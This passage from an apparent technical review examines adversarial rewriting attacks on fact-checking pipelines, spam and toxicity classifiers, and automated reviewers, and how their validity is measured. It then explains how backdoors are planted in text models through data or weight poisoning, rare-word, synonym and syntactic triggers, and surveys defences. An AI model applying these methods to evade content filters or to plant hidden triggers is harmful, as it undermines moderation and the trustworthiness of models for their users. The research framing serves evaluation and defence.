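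The comparison with the token-level attacks is uneven, as Bethany and colleagues acknowledge. TextFooler, TextBugger, DeepWordBug and CLARE need probabilities, which the pipelines don't provide, so Bethany and colleagues ran them on a substitute, a RoBERTa classifier trained on similar claims. That classifier labels claims without searching for evidence, so there is little reason to expect its errors to carry over to systems that do search. The ten-query limit also applied to these attacks, and TextFooler would use more than ten queries just to rank the words in a typical claim.

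Bethany and colleagues argue that most of the gap comes from rewriting whole sentences, citing a simpler version of their attack that never revises its instructions. But that version also submits up to ten rewrites to the real pipeline and stops when one works, so its results can't separate the benefit of rewriting from the benefit of access to the target. The results do show that revising the instructions matters less than having a good paraphraser and several tries. A fairer comparison would be a hard-label word-replacement attack with the same ten queries to the same pipeline.

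Chance may account for some of the successes, as with the five-query attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. If Perplexity wrongly changed its answer on 2.2% of submissions, ten valid rewrites would produce at least one error for 20% of claims, about the rate in the table. Bethany and colleagues ran the attack once and list the randomness of language models among the study's limitations.

In the defence, GPT-4o restates each claim in simpler language before the pipeline processes it. This reduced the success rates by 40% to 65%. The test appears to have used rewrites made against the undefended pipelines, so an attacker who could query the defended version might do better. Bethany and colleagues don't report how the extra step affects accuracy on ordinary claims. The attack costs $0.30 to $0.50 per claim, so a tester could afford to repeat it with the defence in place.

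### When the attacker's model judges the meaning

In Bethany and colleagues' attack, GPT-4o writes the paraphrases and also helps decide whether they keep the original meaning. If the model misses a distinction when writing, it may miss it again when checking, and an invalid paraphrase would then be reported as a success.

In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B used as zero-shot classifiers, meaning that the models were given a prompt describing the task but no training for it. In the main experiments, the target model also ran the attack. It explained why a text had received its label, wrote instructions for changing the text, carried them out and scored the similarity of the result to the original from 1 to 10. The attack had up to eight rounds of feedback.

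| Task | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 63.5% |
| Spam, second dataset | 47.4% | 61.3% |
| Fake news | 65.5% | 100% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 86.0% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 98.9% |

PromptAttack, an earlier attack that asks a language model for fixed kinds of edits such as typos and synonyms, succeeded at most 1.2% of the time on the same tasks. The adaptive attack is clearly better at changing labels, but many of the new labels may be correct because the rewrites can change the text's meaning. In one published example, a tweet that insults a woman calls her "this person" after the rewrite. In another, an obscene tirade becomes a polite complaint. A false claim that a congressman "is responsible for" a loan guarantee becomes a claim that he "supported" it, which could be true.

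Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrites of hateful and toxic texts came out less aggressive. They also found that a simpler version of the attack, run on Llama-3-70B, often kept only fragments of the original spam, which the model still rated as highly similar. The attack often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders. They suggest that a spammer could restore the originals, but the filter would then have a different message to classify. The attack also transferred well, with all the rewritten hate speech fooling a separate detector, but one would expect the same result if the tweets were no longer hateful.

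Sultana and colleagues give a good reason not to rely on embeddings instead. They compared "The project was a complete success, exceeding all expectations" with a sentence calling the project a complete failure that fell short of all expectations. BERTScore rated the pair 0.96, while GPT-4o gave it 1 out of 10. If Kaneko computed BERTScore the same way, that pair would easily pass the 0.85 threshold. A language model can still pass too many bad rewrites, even if it judges them better than an embedding score does.

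Human ratings provide the best reply to the objection. Three PhD students rated how well 64 of Kaneko's abstracts kept their meaning, from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that every claim and detail was the same. The attack's abstracts averaged 1.7 to 1.8, depending on the rater, and plain paraphrases averaged 1.5 to 1.8. Abstracts from PAIR, a jailbreak method that doesn't try to keep the meaning, averaged 0.5 to 0.7. The attack therefore changed the meaning no more than ordinary paraphrasing did, although neither left it completely intact. If the raters gave only 1s and 2s, 20% to 30% of the attack's abstracts had altered, added or lost something.

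Given these ratings, changed claims probably don't explain the higher scores. But the raters didn't judge whether the new abstract deserved a higher score, for instance because it was clearer. Kaneko compares the automated scores with the real ICLR reviews and finds the attacked papers overrated, but the ICLR reviewers had not read the rewritten abstracts.

Przybyła and colleagues asked two linguists to compare successful attacks on the same text without knowing which method had produced each. When the linguists had a preference about which attack better preserved the meaning, they chose the language-model version over the best competing attack in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. Their preferences on naturalness were mixed, and they favoured the competing attacks on fact-checking. These relative judgements show that the rewrites were better than word replacement, but they don't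 establish whether the rewrites were valid.

Bethany and colleagues have only indirect human evidence that their successful rewrites preserve meaning. Three people judged 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims, and the researchers used those judgements to set the similarity thresholds. The judges agreed only moderately on meaning (a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement). Nobody rated the rewrites that succeeded. The attack keeps trying until a rewrite passes every filter and fools the target, so successful rewrites may change the meaning more often than the rewrites in those 200 pairs did.

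### Does scale bring robustness?

Larger models might resist these attacks better because they understand paraphrases better. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* tested this with four classifiers: a small LSTM, BERT, and the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma. Each classifier was tested against the same eight attacks on the same four tasks. A successful attack's score was the altered text's similarity to the original in meaning multiplied by its similarity in characters, and a failed attack scored zero.

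The LSTM was clearly the easiest to fool, but BERT was the most robust on three of the four tasks. In fact-checking, the best attack on the larger Gemma scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT, even though Gemma was more accurate on unaltered text. Przybyła and colleagues later tested their language-model attack on the same four types of classifier, and again the larger models were not necessarily more robust than BERT. This is the most direct comparison of older and newer models under feedback-guided rewriting, but it includes no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

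Robustness also varies unevenly with size among reward models, which score other models' answers. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three from the same family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, but attacks that insert a sentence succeeded more often as size increased.

Some other comparisons are too weak to support firm conclusions. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, altered exam questions and found that an 11-billion-parameter Llama model lost 17 percentage points of accuracy while a 3-billion-parameter one lost 8. But they had built the attack on the larger model, and when they built it on the smaller one, the smaller model also lost 17 points.

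Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report that BERT-Attack never succeeded against RoBERTa, but they attacked only seven inputs. Even a model that failed a third of the time would withstand all seven attacks about 6% of the time. Their BERT sentiment classifier was right on only 48% of unaltered texts, no better than guessing between two labels. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) left Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B out of its robustness benchmark because they were less accurate than BERT before any attack.

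In a synthetic setting, however, *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) found that adding capacity reduced adversarial risk more than any other defence tested. A much larger experiment on real classifiers gave mixed results. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters and attacked them by adding tokens to the end of the text. On film reviews, the gradient-based attack GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, increasing the size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful. These attacks add nonsense instead of paraphrasing, so the pattern may not apply to rewriting.

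The automated reviewers and zero-shot classifiers in this section were much larger than BERT, and the attacks still changed many of their outputs. But GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Sonnet 4 all have more capable successors, and none of these experiments ran the same rewriting attack on both a BERT-sized classifier and a leading model from 2026. It is therefore unknown how much more robust the newest models are to this kind of attack.

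Training on attacks seems to matter more for robustness than size alone. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. For every model they studied, an attacker could keep the same success rate while increasing computation more slowly than the defender, but this advantage shrank as the models grew.

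## Checking validity and reporting the success rate

Before reporting a success rate, a tester has to check that each altered text still has the same correct answer as the original and stays within the other limits in the threat model.

### Four kinds of constraint

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sort these limits into four kinds. The table lists the tests they suggest and shows how an altered version of "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" can break each kind of limit.

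| Constraint | A version that breaks it | Test with people | Automatic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserve the meaning, and require an average of 4 | similarity of word or sentence embeddings |
| Grammar | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | compare both versions and say whether the changes added errors | grammar checker |
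| Overlap | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | not needed | edit distance, or the share of short sequences in common |
| Non-suspicion | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | pick out the altered texts from a shuffled mix | classifier trained to recognise altered text |

Few attackers need to preserve meaning, keep the grammar correct, overlap heavily with the original text and avoid suspicion all at once. A paraphrase can keep the meaning with little overlap, and misspelling attacks don't need correct grammar. Whether a text looks suspicious also depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a young child's homework may look odd in an academic paper.

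An edit that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves its correct label, but not always. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. In sentiment analysis, an edit can easily change the meaning without changing the label. For example, "the music is superb" and "the acting is superb" mean different things, but both are positive.

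### Two well-known attacks under the four constraints

Morris and colleagues checked TextFooler's attacks on BERT and the genetic attack on an LSTM. Ten crowdworkers rated each of 100 successful examples per attack and dataset. The average rating for preserving meaning was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both well below the required 4.

Jin and colleagues, who created TextFooler, had reported a similarity score of 0.91 out of 1 on film-review sentences. The wording of the question probably explains part of the difference. Jin's judges decided whether two sentences were similar, and sentences that share most of their words look similar even when they mean different things. Morris and colleagues highlighted the changes and asked whether they preserved the meaning.

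The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "A grates, lanky flick". Crowdworkers shown a mix of original and altered film-review sentences marked 57% of TextFooler's sentences as computer-altered, compared with 19% of the originals.

The researchers then looked for the thresholds at which people, on average, agreed that the meaning had survived, and found a cosine similarity of 0.9 between the old and new words and 0.98 between the old and new sentences. The version of TextFooler they tested used a word threshold of 0.5, lower than the 0.7 in the original paper. They added the new thresholds and LanguageTool to an attack called TFAdjusted, which otherwise searches the same way as TextFooler. The table gives success rates against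 BERT.

| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 71.1 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 87.9 |
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 76.0 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | 87.3 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | 80.3 |

Meaning ratings rose to 4.06 on IMDB and 4.18 on the film-review sentences, but only to 3.94 on Yelp. The word threshold caused most of the drop in the success rate. Without it, the rate went back up to between 53% and 87%, depending on the dataset.

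The low rates may understate BERT's weakness to synonyms. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) point out in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that such strict thresholds also reject acceptable replacements that score lower. TFAdjusted also takes its candidates from a single embedding table, so an attack with a better source of synonyms might succeed more often.

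In the same study, Morris and colleagues compared greedy and genetic search on 1,000 film-review sentences under identical constraints. With TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% and the greedy search on 91.1%. With TFAdjusted's stricter constraints, they succeeded on 12.0% and 10.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. TextFooler's higher published success rate therefore came from looser constraints, not a better search. As in earlier tests, the genetic search needed far more queries than the greedy one, averaging 3,226 against 77 under TextFooler's constraints and 4,432 against 27 under TFAdjusted's.

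### Where the bad synonyms come from

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the problem to the lists of candidate words. In the film-review sentence "I highly recommend it", "commend" is a synonym of "recommend" in the right sense. WordNet also lists "urge", but for the sense of pushing for something, which doesn't fit here. PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet regardless of sense.

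One study examined 26,600 words that PWWS had swapped in 4,140 adversarial news texts. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the original word in the sense used in the text, while 75.4% matched a different sense of the word. A further 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a verb turned into a noun.

Candidates from embeddings and from BERT looked even worse. The table shows what an average list of 30 contained.

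| Source of candidates | Right-sense synonyms | Wrong-sense synonyms | Other forms of the word | Antonyms | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
| BERT, with the word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |
| BERT, with the word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 27.99 |

Chiang and Lee found that the usual constraints on an attack miss many of the bad candidates they are meant to remove. Word-embedding similarity filtered out antonyms almost perfectly, but it was poor at separating right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It also tended to rate another form of the same verb, such as "recommends" for "recommend", as more similar than a true synonym, so a stricter threshold favours ungrammatical verb forms. The sentence encoder gave about the same similarity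 whether the new words were synonyms or antonyms.

LanguageTool doesn't reliably catch incorrect verb forms. When Chiang and Lee introduced an average of 4.37 verb errors into each of 1,039 news texts, it reported an average of 0.97 errors per text. TFAdjusted's examples contain no new errors that LanguageTool can detect, which is a much weaker guarantee than correct grammar. Any automatic constraint has this weakness, because an attack keeps searching until it finds an example that passes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples (2020)* attacks the constraints directly by replacing words with antonyms while keeping sentence similarity as high as possible.

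The 20.2% probably understates how many replacements were acceptable. A program assigned a sense to each original word, and its mistakes could cause synonyms for the right sense to be classified as wrong-sense. WordNet also leaves out many words that would fit the context, and nobody rated the candidates in the "everything else" category.

### Changed meaning, same answer

Hauser and colleagues reached an even harsher conclusion, estimating that about 4% of TextFooler's successes and about 1% of BAE's were valid. Crowdworkers rated, from 1 to 7, whether single replacements in a short stretch of text preserved its meaning. For TextFooler, 24% of the replacements scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). If a share p of replacements is acceptable, the chance that all i replacements in an attack are acceptable is roughly pⁱ. With p = 0.24, that gives 24% for one replacement and 1.4% for three. The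 estimates take into account how many words the attacks actually changed.

The formula treats the replacements as independent, which they aren't. More importantly, it counts a text as invalid if a single replacement changes the meaning, even if the correct label stays the same.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested the label instead. They showed 378 adults original and altered reviews, one at a time, and asked whether each was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it. The altered reviews came from nine word-replacement attacks, seven of which appear in the table.

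| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Faster version of the genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

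Readers' accuracy in judging sentiment did not differ significantly between TextFooler's altered texts and the originals. So TextFooler rarely changes the sentiment, although it often damages the meaning. For texts altered by BAE and CLARE, readers' accuracy was close to chance.

The first row matters because readers mislabelled 11.2% of the original texts too. Suppose they make mistakes at the same rate on altered texts, and that every invalid text has the opposite label. If v is the share of valid texts, then

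0.888v + 0.112(1 − v) = 0.719

which gives v = 0.78 for the nine attacks together, instead of the raw 72%. The same correction gives 96% for TextFooler and 57% for BAE. It is rough, since some altered texts are merely unclear, but without the original texts for comparison it would be impossible to make at all.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that changing more words made readers more suspicious but had no measurable effect on validity. Limiting the number of changed words therefore does not remove the need to check the label.

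Results from other human checks on sentiment and similar tasks vary widely. *TextShield (2023)* reports that 93.0% to 96.4% of sampled texts from four attacks kept their true label. The figure for PWWS was 95.0%, about 20 points higher than in the larger study. Jin and colleagues found that the labels for original and altered texts agreed 92% of the time on film-review sentences but 85% on SNLI, where changing one noun can break the relation between two sentences.

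Fact-checking is harder still, because almost any change to a claim can affect whether it is true. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack (2025)* reports that human judges in a competition found that 7% of its altered fact-checking texts kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense, although the automatic scores had been good. Nearly all the texts came from attacking a model trained to resist attacks, which may have pushed the search towards more damaging changes.

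The threat model determines which of these results matter. As Chen and colleagues argued, someone posting an insult only needs readers to recognise it, so the 60.3% suspicion rate is no obstacle to them. It is a serious problem for someone writing a fake review, and a plagiarist also needs the text to be grammatical.

Suspicion rates also differ between settings. In *Breaking the Reviewer (2025)*, which attacked automated peer review, readers found synonym changes in research papers hard to locate even when they knew the papers had been altered.

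### Language models as judges of validity

Checking thousands of texts by hand is slow, so many recent papers use language models instead. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks (2026)* tested one model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, against two people on 150 examples. The model agreed with each person about whether two texts had the same meaning (kappa of 0.68 and 0.64) about as well as the two people agreed with each other (0.63). But of the texts the model accepted as equivalent, one person rejected 18.5% and the other 10.7%.

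*Beyond Global Scalars (2026)* used both GPT-4o and human raters to check texts rewritten to fool detectors of AI writing. GPT-4o rated how well the rewrites preserved meaning, and its average ratings for the 36 rewriting methods ranged from 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5. Three people then examined 300 pairs and found at least 92% of the rewrites fluent and faithful to the topic. A rewrite can stay on topic and still change a claim, so this test wouldn't be strict enough for fact-checking.

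People still need to check validity when several models are used as judges. In *S1-Evo (2026)*, which adds misleading evidence to a model's input, GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-flash and DeepSeek-v4.1-flash classified 96.75% of 400 successful attacks as leaving the correct answer unchanged. But three models trained on similar data may miss the same changes to the correct answer.

When the judge simply labels the altered text, the text can fail either because its correct label changed or because the attack fooled the judge too. *LBA* used GPT-4o this way to check several hard-label attacks, and 62% to 93% of HQA-Attack's texts passed, depending on the dataset. Synonym attacks do fool GPT-4o, so this test may reject some of the most effective valid examples.

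Results from a different task, judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, suggest caution about using language models as judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety (2026)* compared model judges with human labels on jailbreak attempts and found that the judges were only slightly better than chance and tended to inflate the success rate. It is sensible to use a model judge to screen a large set, then have people label a random sample and use their labels to correct the total.

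Human-written attacks need checking as well. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models (2026)* asked people and language models to reword statements to fool a classifier without changing their meaning. The researchers excluded 70 of 293 human attempts (24%) and none of the models' attempts for departing too far from the facts.

### Working out the success rate

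Suppose a tester attacks a classifier on 1,000 texts. The classifier labels 920 of them correctly before the attack, and the attack changes 690 of those to a wrong label. People then judge a random sample of the 690 altered texts and find that 40% are valid, which suggests that about 276 of the 690 successes are valid.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 920 / 1,000 | 92% |
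| Nominal attack success rate | 690 / 920 | 75% |
| Validity-adjusted success rate | 276 / 920 | 30% |
| Accuracy after the attack | (920 − 690) / 1,000 | 23% |
| Accuracy after the attack, counting only valid changes | (920 − 276) / 1,000 | 64.4% |

The adjusted success rate is more precise when people judge more texts. If they judged 100 texts, the 95% confidence interval for validity runs from about 30% to 50%, so the adjusted success rate could be from 23% to 37%. With 400 texts, the range for the adjusted rate narrows to roughly 26% to 34%.

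The adjusted rate can also be too low. Most attacks stop at the first text that changes the label. If that text is invalid, the adjusted rate counts the attack as a failure, even though it might have found a valid text by searching further. A tester can reduce this error by letting the attack continue after a text is rejected, or by tightening the constraints and running it again.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports an adjusted measure of this kind, a "curated" success rate that counts only examples that survive several rounds of filtering. It stayed below 11% for every attack and task tested. According to the abstract, this is because around 90% of the examples are invalid, either changing the meaning or misleading people.

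The detailed results tell a different story. For word-level attacks on film-review sentences, the filters removed 89.6% of the examples, made up as follows:

- 61.5% failed to fool two other models.
- 16.0% changed more than 15% of the words.
- 8.1% didn't get the same label from at least four of five people.
- 3.9% got a label that people agreed on, but it differed from the original.

People rejected only about 12 of the 89.6 percentage points. An example that fools one model but not two others can be valid. However, people saw only 22.5% of the examples and rejected about half of those, so validity was still a problem. The transfer filter may have made it worse, because if an edit changes the correct answer, good models should all change their answers, and the example will pass the filter.

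Even after correction, a low success rate describes only the texts the tester started from. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) studied sentiment classifiers trained to resist synonym replacement, on which ordinary attacks succeeded 23.0% to 71.6% of the time. They changed each test sentence slightly, not necessarily keeping its meaning, then looked for a single synonym swap that altered the prediction. For about 96% of the test sentences, they found a version open to such a swap, after changing 1.3 words on average. A model can therefore treat "film" and "movie" alike in one sentence but not in a very similar one.

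### A checklist for reading an attack paper

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness (2019)* gives a checklist for papers about defences and warns researchers not to follow it mindlessly. These questions serve as a similar checklist for papers about attacks on text.

1. **What can the attacker see and spend?** Preparatory queries count too.
2. **Which inputs are in the denominator?** It should contain only those the model got right. *PivotAttack (2026)* leaves out texts that a large language model refuses to process. If a model refuses 200 of 1,000 texts and the attack fools it on 240 of the others, the success rate is 30% without the refusals and 24% with them. For a content filter, a refusal may be exactly what the defender wanted.
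3. **What counts as a success?** A wrong label, any changed label and a "not enough information" answer are different outcomes.
4. **Did every attack work under the same constraints?** If not, the winner may just have had the loosest ones.
5. **Who checked validity, and how?** Look for the number of texts, the exact question, how far the judges agreed, and whether they also labelled unaltered texts. The sample should come from the successful attacks.
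6. **If a language model was the judge, did people check it?** It should also be a different model from the attacker and the target.
7. **Can you work out a validity-adjusted success rate?** If the paper doesn't give one, multiply the nominal rate by the share of successful texts that people judged valid.
8. **How accurate was the model before the attack?** A classifier that was barely better than guessing tells you little about robustness.
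9. **How much of the success could be chance?** For a model whose answers vary, look for a comparison with harmless rewordings.
10. **Are the rates comparable at all?** Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many claims about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on success rates that measure different things. Their main example is jailbreaking, but the same goes for two synonym attacks tested on different texts, with different budgets and different ideas of a synonym.

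## How backdoor attacks are planted and triggered

A backdoor attacker plants a weakness in a model during training, usually by tampering with some of the training examples, whereas an evasion attacker looks for existing weaknesses in a finished model.

Let each training example be a pair (x, y), a text and its correct label. The attacker chooses a target label y* and a trigger t, which is a fixed way of changing a text, such as inserting a certain word. For some of the examples, they replace (x, y) with (t(x), y*). Training on the mixture minimises

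Σ J(x, y) over the clean examples + Σ J(t(x), y*) over the poisoned examples

where J is the loss on one example. The model can keep both sums low by learning the ordinary task and one extra rule, that the trigger means y*. If the attack works, the model labels ordinary texts correctly and gives y* to almost any text with the trigger in it.

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, poisoned 100 of 10,000 film reviews, a rate of 1%. They inserted the same sentence, about having watched a 3D film last weekend, at random places in negative reviews and changed the labels to positive. The resulting LSTM classified about 95% of negative reviews as positive when they contained the sentence. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed within 2% of a clean model's, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the backdoor.

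The attack success rate is measured only on texts whose correct label is not y*, since even a clean model would give y* to most of the rest. Unlike someone searching for a universal adversarial trigger, a backdoor attacker picks the trigger words first and then changes the model to respond to them.

### What the attacker controls

| Attacker | Controls | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | some of the training examples | the victim can inspect the examples and chooses how to train |
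| Publisher of weights | all training up to release | the victim's own fine-tuning may erase the backdoor |
| Outsourced trainer | the data and the whole training process | the customer can test the finished model |

An attacker who supplies training data may need very little access. Spam filters learn from users' reports and language models learn from web pages, so the attacker can contribute examples just by using a service or posting online. An attacker who is hired to train the model has the most freedom, because they can adjust the trigger and the model to fit each other before handing the model over.

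Attackers can choose a backdoor trigger phrase that other people already use, such as a company's name. Ordinary users then set off the backdoor without knowing it, so the attackers do not need to submit text containing the trigger themselves.

### Rare words and poisoned weights

The easiest triggers to spot are meaningless tokens such as "cf" and "bb". Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) used them in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, taking the role of an attacker who publishes model weights. They poisoned BERT, fine-tuned it on clean data as a victim would, and checked whether the backdoor survived.

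Fine-tuning can undo a backdoor by accident. Let L_P be the loss that measures how well the trigger works and L_FT the victim's fine-tuning loss. A small fine-tuning step of size η changes L_P by about

−η · (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

If the two gradients are (1, −2) and (1, 1), their product is −1, and a step of 0.1 raises L_P by about 0.1, which weakens the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues therefore trained the poisoned weights to minimise

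L_P + λ · max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The second term penalises weights at which the two goals conflict, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Before this training, the attackers also replaced each trigger word's embedding with the average embedding of ten words that strongly suggest the target label, such as "great" for positive reviews. Fine-tuning hardly changes the embedding of a word that is rare in its data.

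The attacker may not know the victim's dataset, so Kurita and colleagues also prepared the attack on a different dataset for a similar task. The table gives success rates, with the model's score on clean text in brackets.

| Task | Clean model | Attacker has the victim's data | Attacker has similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | (92.9) | 100% (92.3) | 100% (92.2) |
| Toxicity | (80.2) | 100% (79.3) | 96.7% (80.7) |
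| Spam | (99.0) | 57.8% (98.8) | 60.5% (68.8) |

Poisoning without the penalty or the new embeddings succeeded only 14.5% of the time on sentiment when the attacker prepared it on IMDB reviews. Spam filters were much harder to attack, perhaps because the emails contained such obvious signs of spam, and with similar data the attack ruined the filter's ordinary performance. The sentiment backdoor also weakened, succeeding 50% to 63% of the time, when the victim used a higher learning rate and smaller batches, which a publisher can't control.

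*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) addresses the same problem by planting the backdoor in the model's first layers, on the grounds that fine-tuning removes it from the higher ones. The trigger can also be a meaningful word instead of nonsense. When Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies as triggers, the sentiment backdoor worked every time.

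### Fixed sentences and learned synonyms

A fixed sentence such as Dai and Chen's is less conspicuous than "cf", because it is grammatical and the attacker can put it where it fits. But every poisoned example contains the same sentence, so anyone who looks for repeated text can find it. (Recent papers sometimes call this backdoor AddSent, the name of Jia and Liang's test-time attack on reading comprehension.)

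A trigger made of synonyms leaves no repeated string in the poisoned text. *Turn the Combination Lock* (Qi and colleagues, 2021) introduced LWS, a method whose trigger is a combination of word substitutions that varies with the text. A second network, the trigger inserter, chooses the substitutions. According to the survey *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023), the inserter trains jointly with the victim model and keeps changing its choices until the model reliably gives the target label. The attacker therefore needs control over training, which an outsourced trainer has but someone who only supplies data does not.

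The joint training makes LWS more effective than simpler substitution attacks. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports success rates on film-review sentences of 92.25% for LWS and about 59% for the simpler attacks. Gan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, measured 97.2% for LWS on the same dataset, but the model's accuracy on clean text fell from 92.3% to 88.6%, which a user who knew what accuracy to expect might notice.

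### Hidden Killer: syntax as the trigger

Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, used a sentence's syntax as the trigger, so the attack inserts no fixed word or sentence. It needs SCPN, the network that rewrites a sentence to fit a chosen syntactic template, and has three steps:

1. **Choose a rare template.** An automatic parser counts how often each of SCPN's 20 templates occurs in the training set, and the attacker takes the rarest. For all three datasets this was S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.), a subordinate clause followed by a comma and a main clause. It made up 0.01% of the film-review training set, which is about one sentence in 6,920.
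2. **Rewrite some training sentences.** SCPN turns a random sample into this form. "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". Filters remove outputs that repeat words or that GPT-2 finds very improbable.
3. **Relabel and train.** The rewritten sentences get the target label and replace the originals.

To set off the backdoor, the attacker rewrites a new text in the same way.

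Qi and colleagues raised the poisoning rate as long as doing so strengthened the attack and lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. They chose 20%, or 30% if the victim would fine-tune the model again on clean data. The table shows the results for BERT.

| Dataset | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored | Success rate | Success after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
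| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.2% | 90.9% | 98.2% | 91.5% |
| Offensive language (OLID) | 82.9% | 82.5% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| News topics (AG) | 94.5% | 94.1% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

These success rates include texts that a clean model would also have got wrong. The poisoning rate is also high, at a fifth of the training set. On SST-2 that means rewriting 1,384 sentences, whereas Dai and Chen altered 100 reviews out of 10,000. A weight publisher or outsourced trainer could easily poison a fifth of the data, but a data supplier would have to provide that much of the training set.

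The choice of template affected the results less than one might expect. The most common template, S(NP)(VP)(.), already appeared in 32% of ordinary training sentences, yet the backdoor still succeeded 88.9% of the time on validation data. If the model had labelled every sentence with this template positive, it would have misjudged roughly half of those sentences, but its accuracy on clean data was 86.6%, less than four points below the figure for the rarest template. The model must have been recognising something else in SCPN's output, such as its characteristic wording. Even with the rarest template, the model may not have needed to learn much syntax, because all seven poisoned sentences that Qi and colleagues print begin with a word like "when", "if" or "because".

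To test whether people could spot the rewriting, Qi and colleagues mixed 40 poisoned sentences with 160 normal ones. The annotators' F1 score for finding poisoned sentences was 9.9 out of 100, meaning they correctly identified only two or three. They scored 72.5 when the trigger was a rare word and 86.8 when it was a fixed sentence. In a similar test by Gan and colleagues, annotators were better at spotting SCPN's sentences. SCPN handles some inputs badly. For example, it turned "an hour and a half of joyful solo performance" into "when you were an hour, it was a success".

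Qi and colleagues then tried three ways of cleaning a text before the backdoored model reads it. The first, ONION, is a filter that deletes words whose removal makes the text much more probable under a language model. The second, back-translation, translates the text into Chinese and back. The third uses SCPN itself to rewrite every text to the most common template. The table gives success rates against BERT on SST-2.

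| Trigger | No defence | ONION | Back-translation | Rewriting to a common template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 40.3% | 49.9% | 58.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 66.4% |
| Syntax | 98.2% | 98.0% | 91.6% | 62.0% |

ONION fails against Hidden Killer's syntactic trigger because no single word is out of place. Back-translation does little better, probably because translation tends to keep the order of the clauses. It worked better against LWS, lowering the attack's success rate to 74.1% in Gan and colleagues' tests, because translation changes the chosen synonyms. Only changing the syntax had much effect on Hidden Killer, but it also lowered a clean model's accuracy from 92.2% to 82.0%. Back-translation lowered that accuracy to 85.1%, and Qi and colleagues consider both methods impractical because of these losses.

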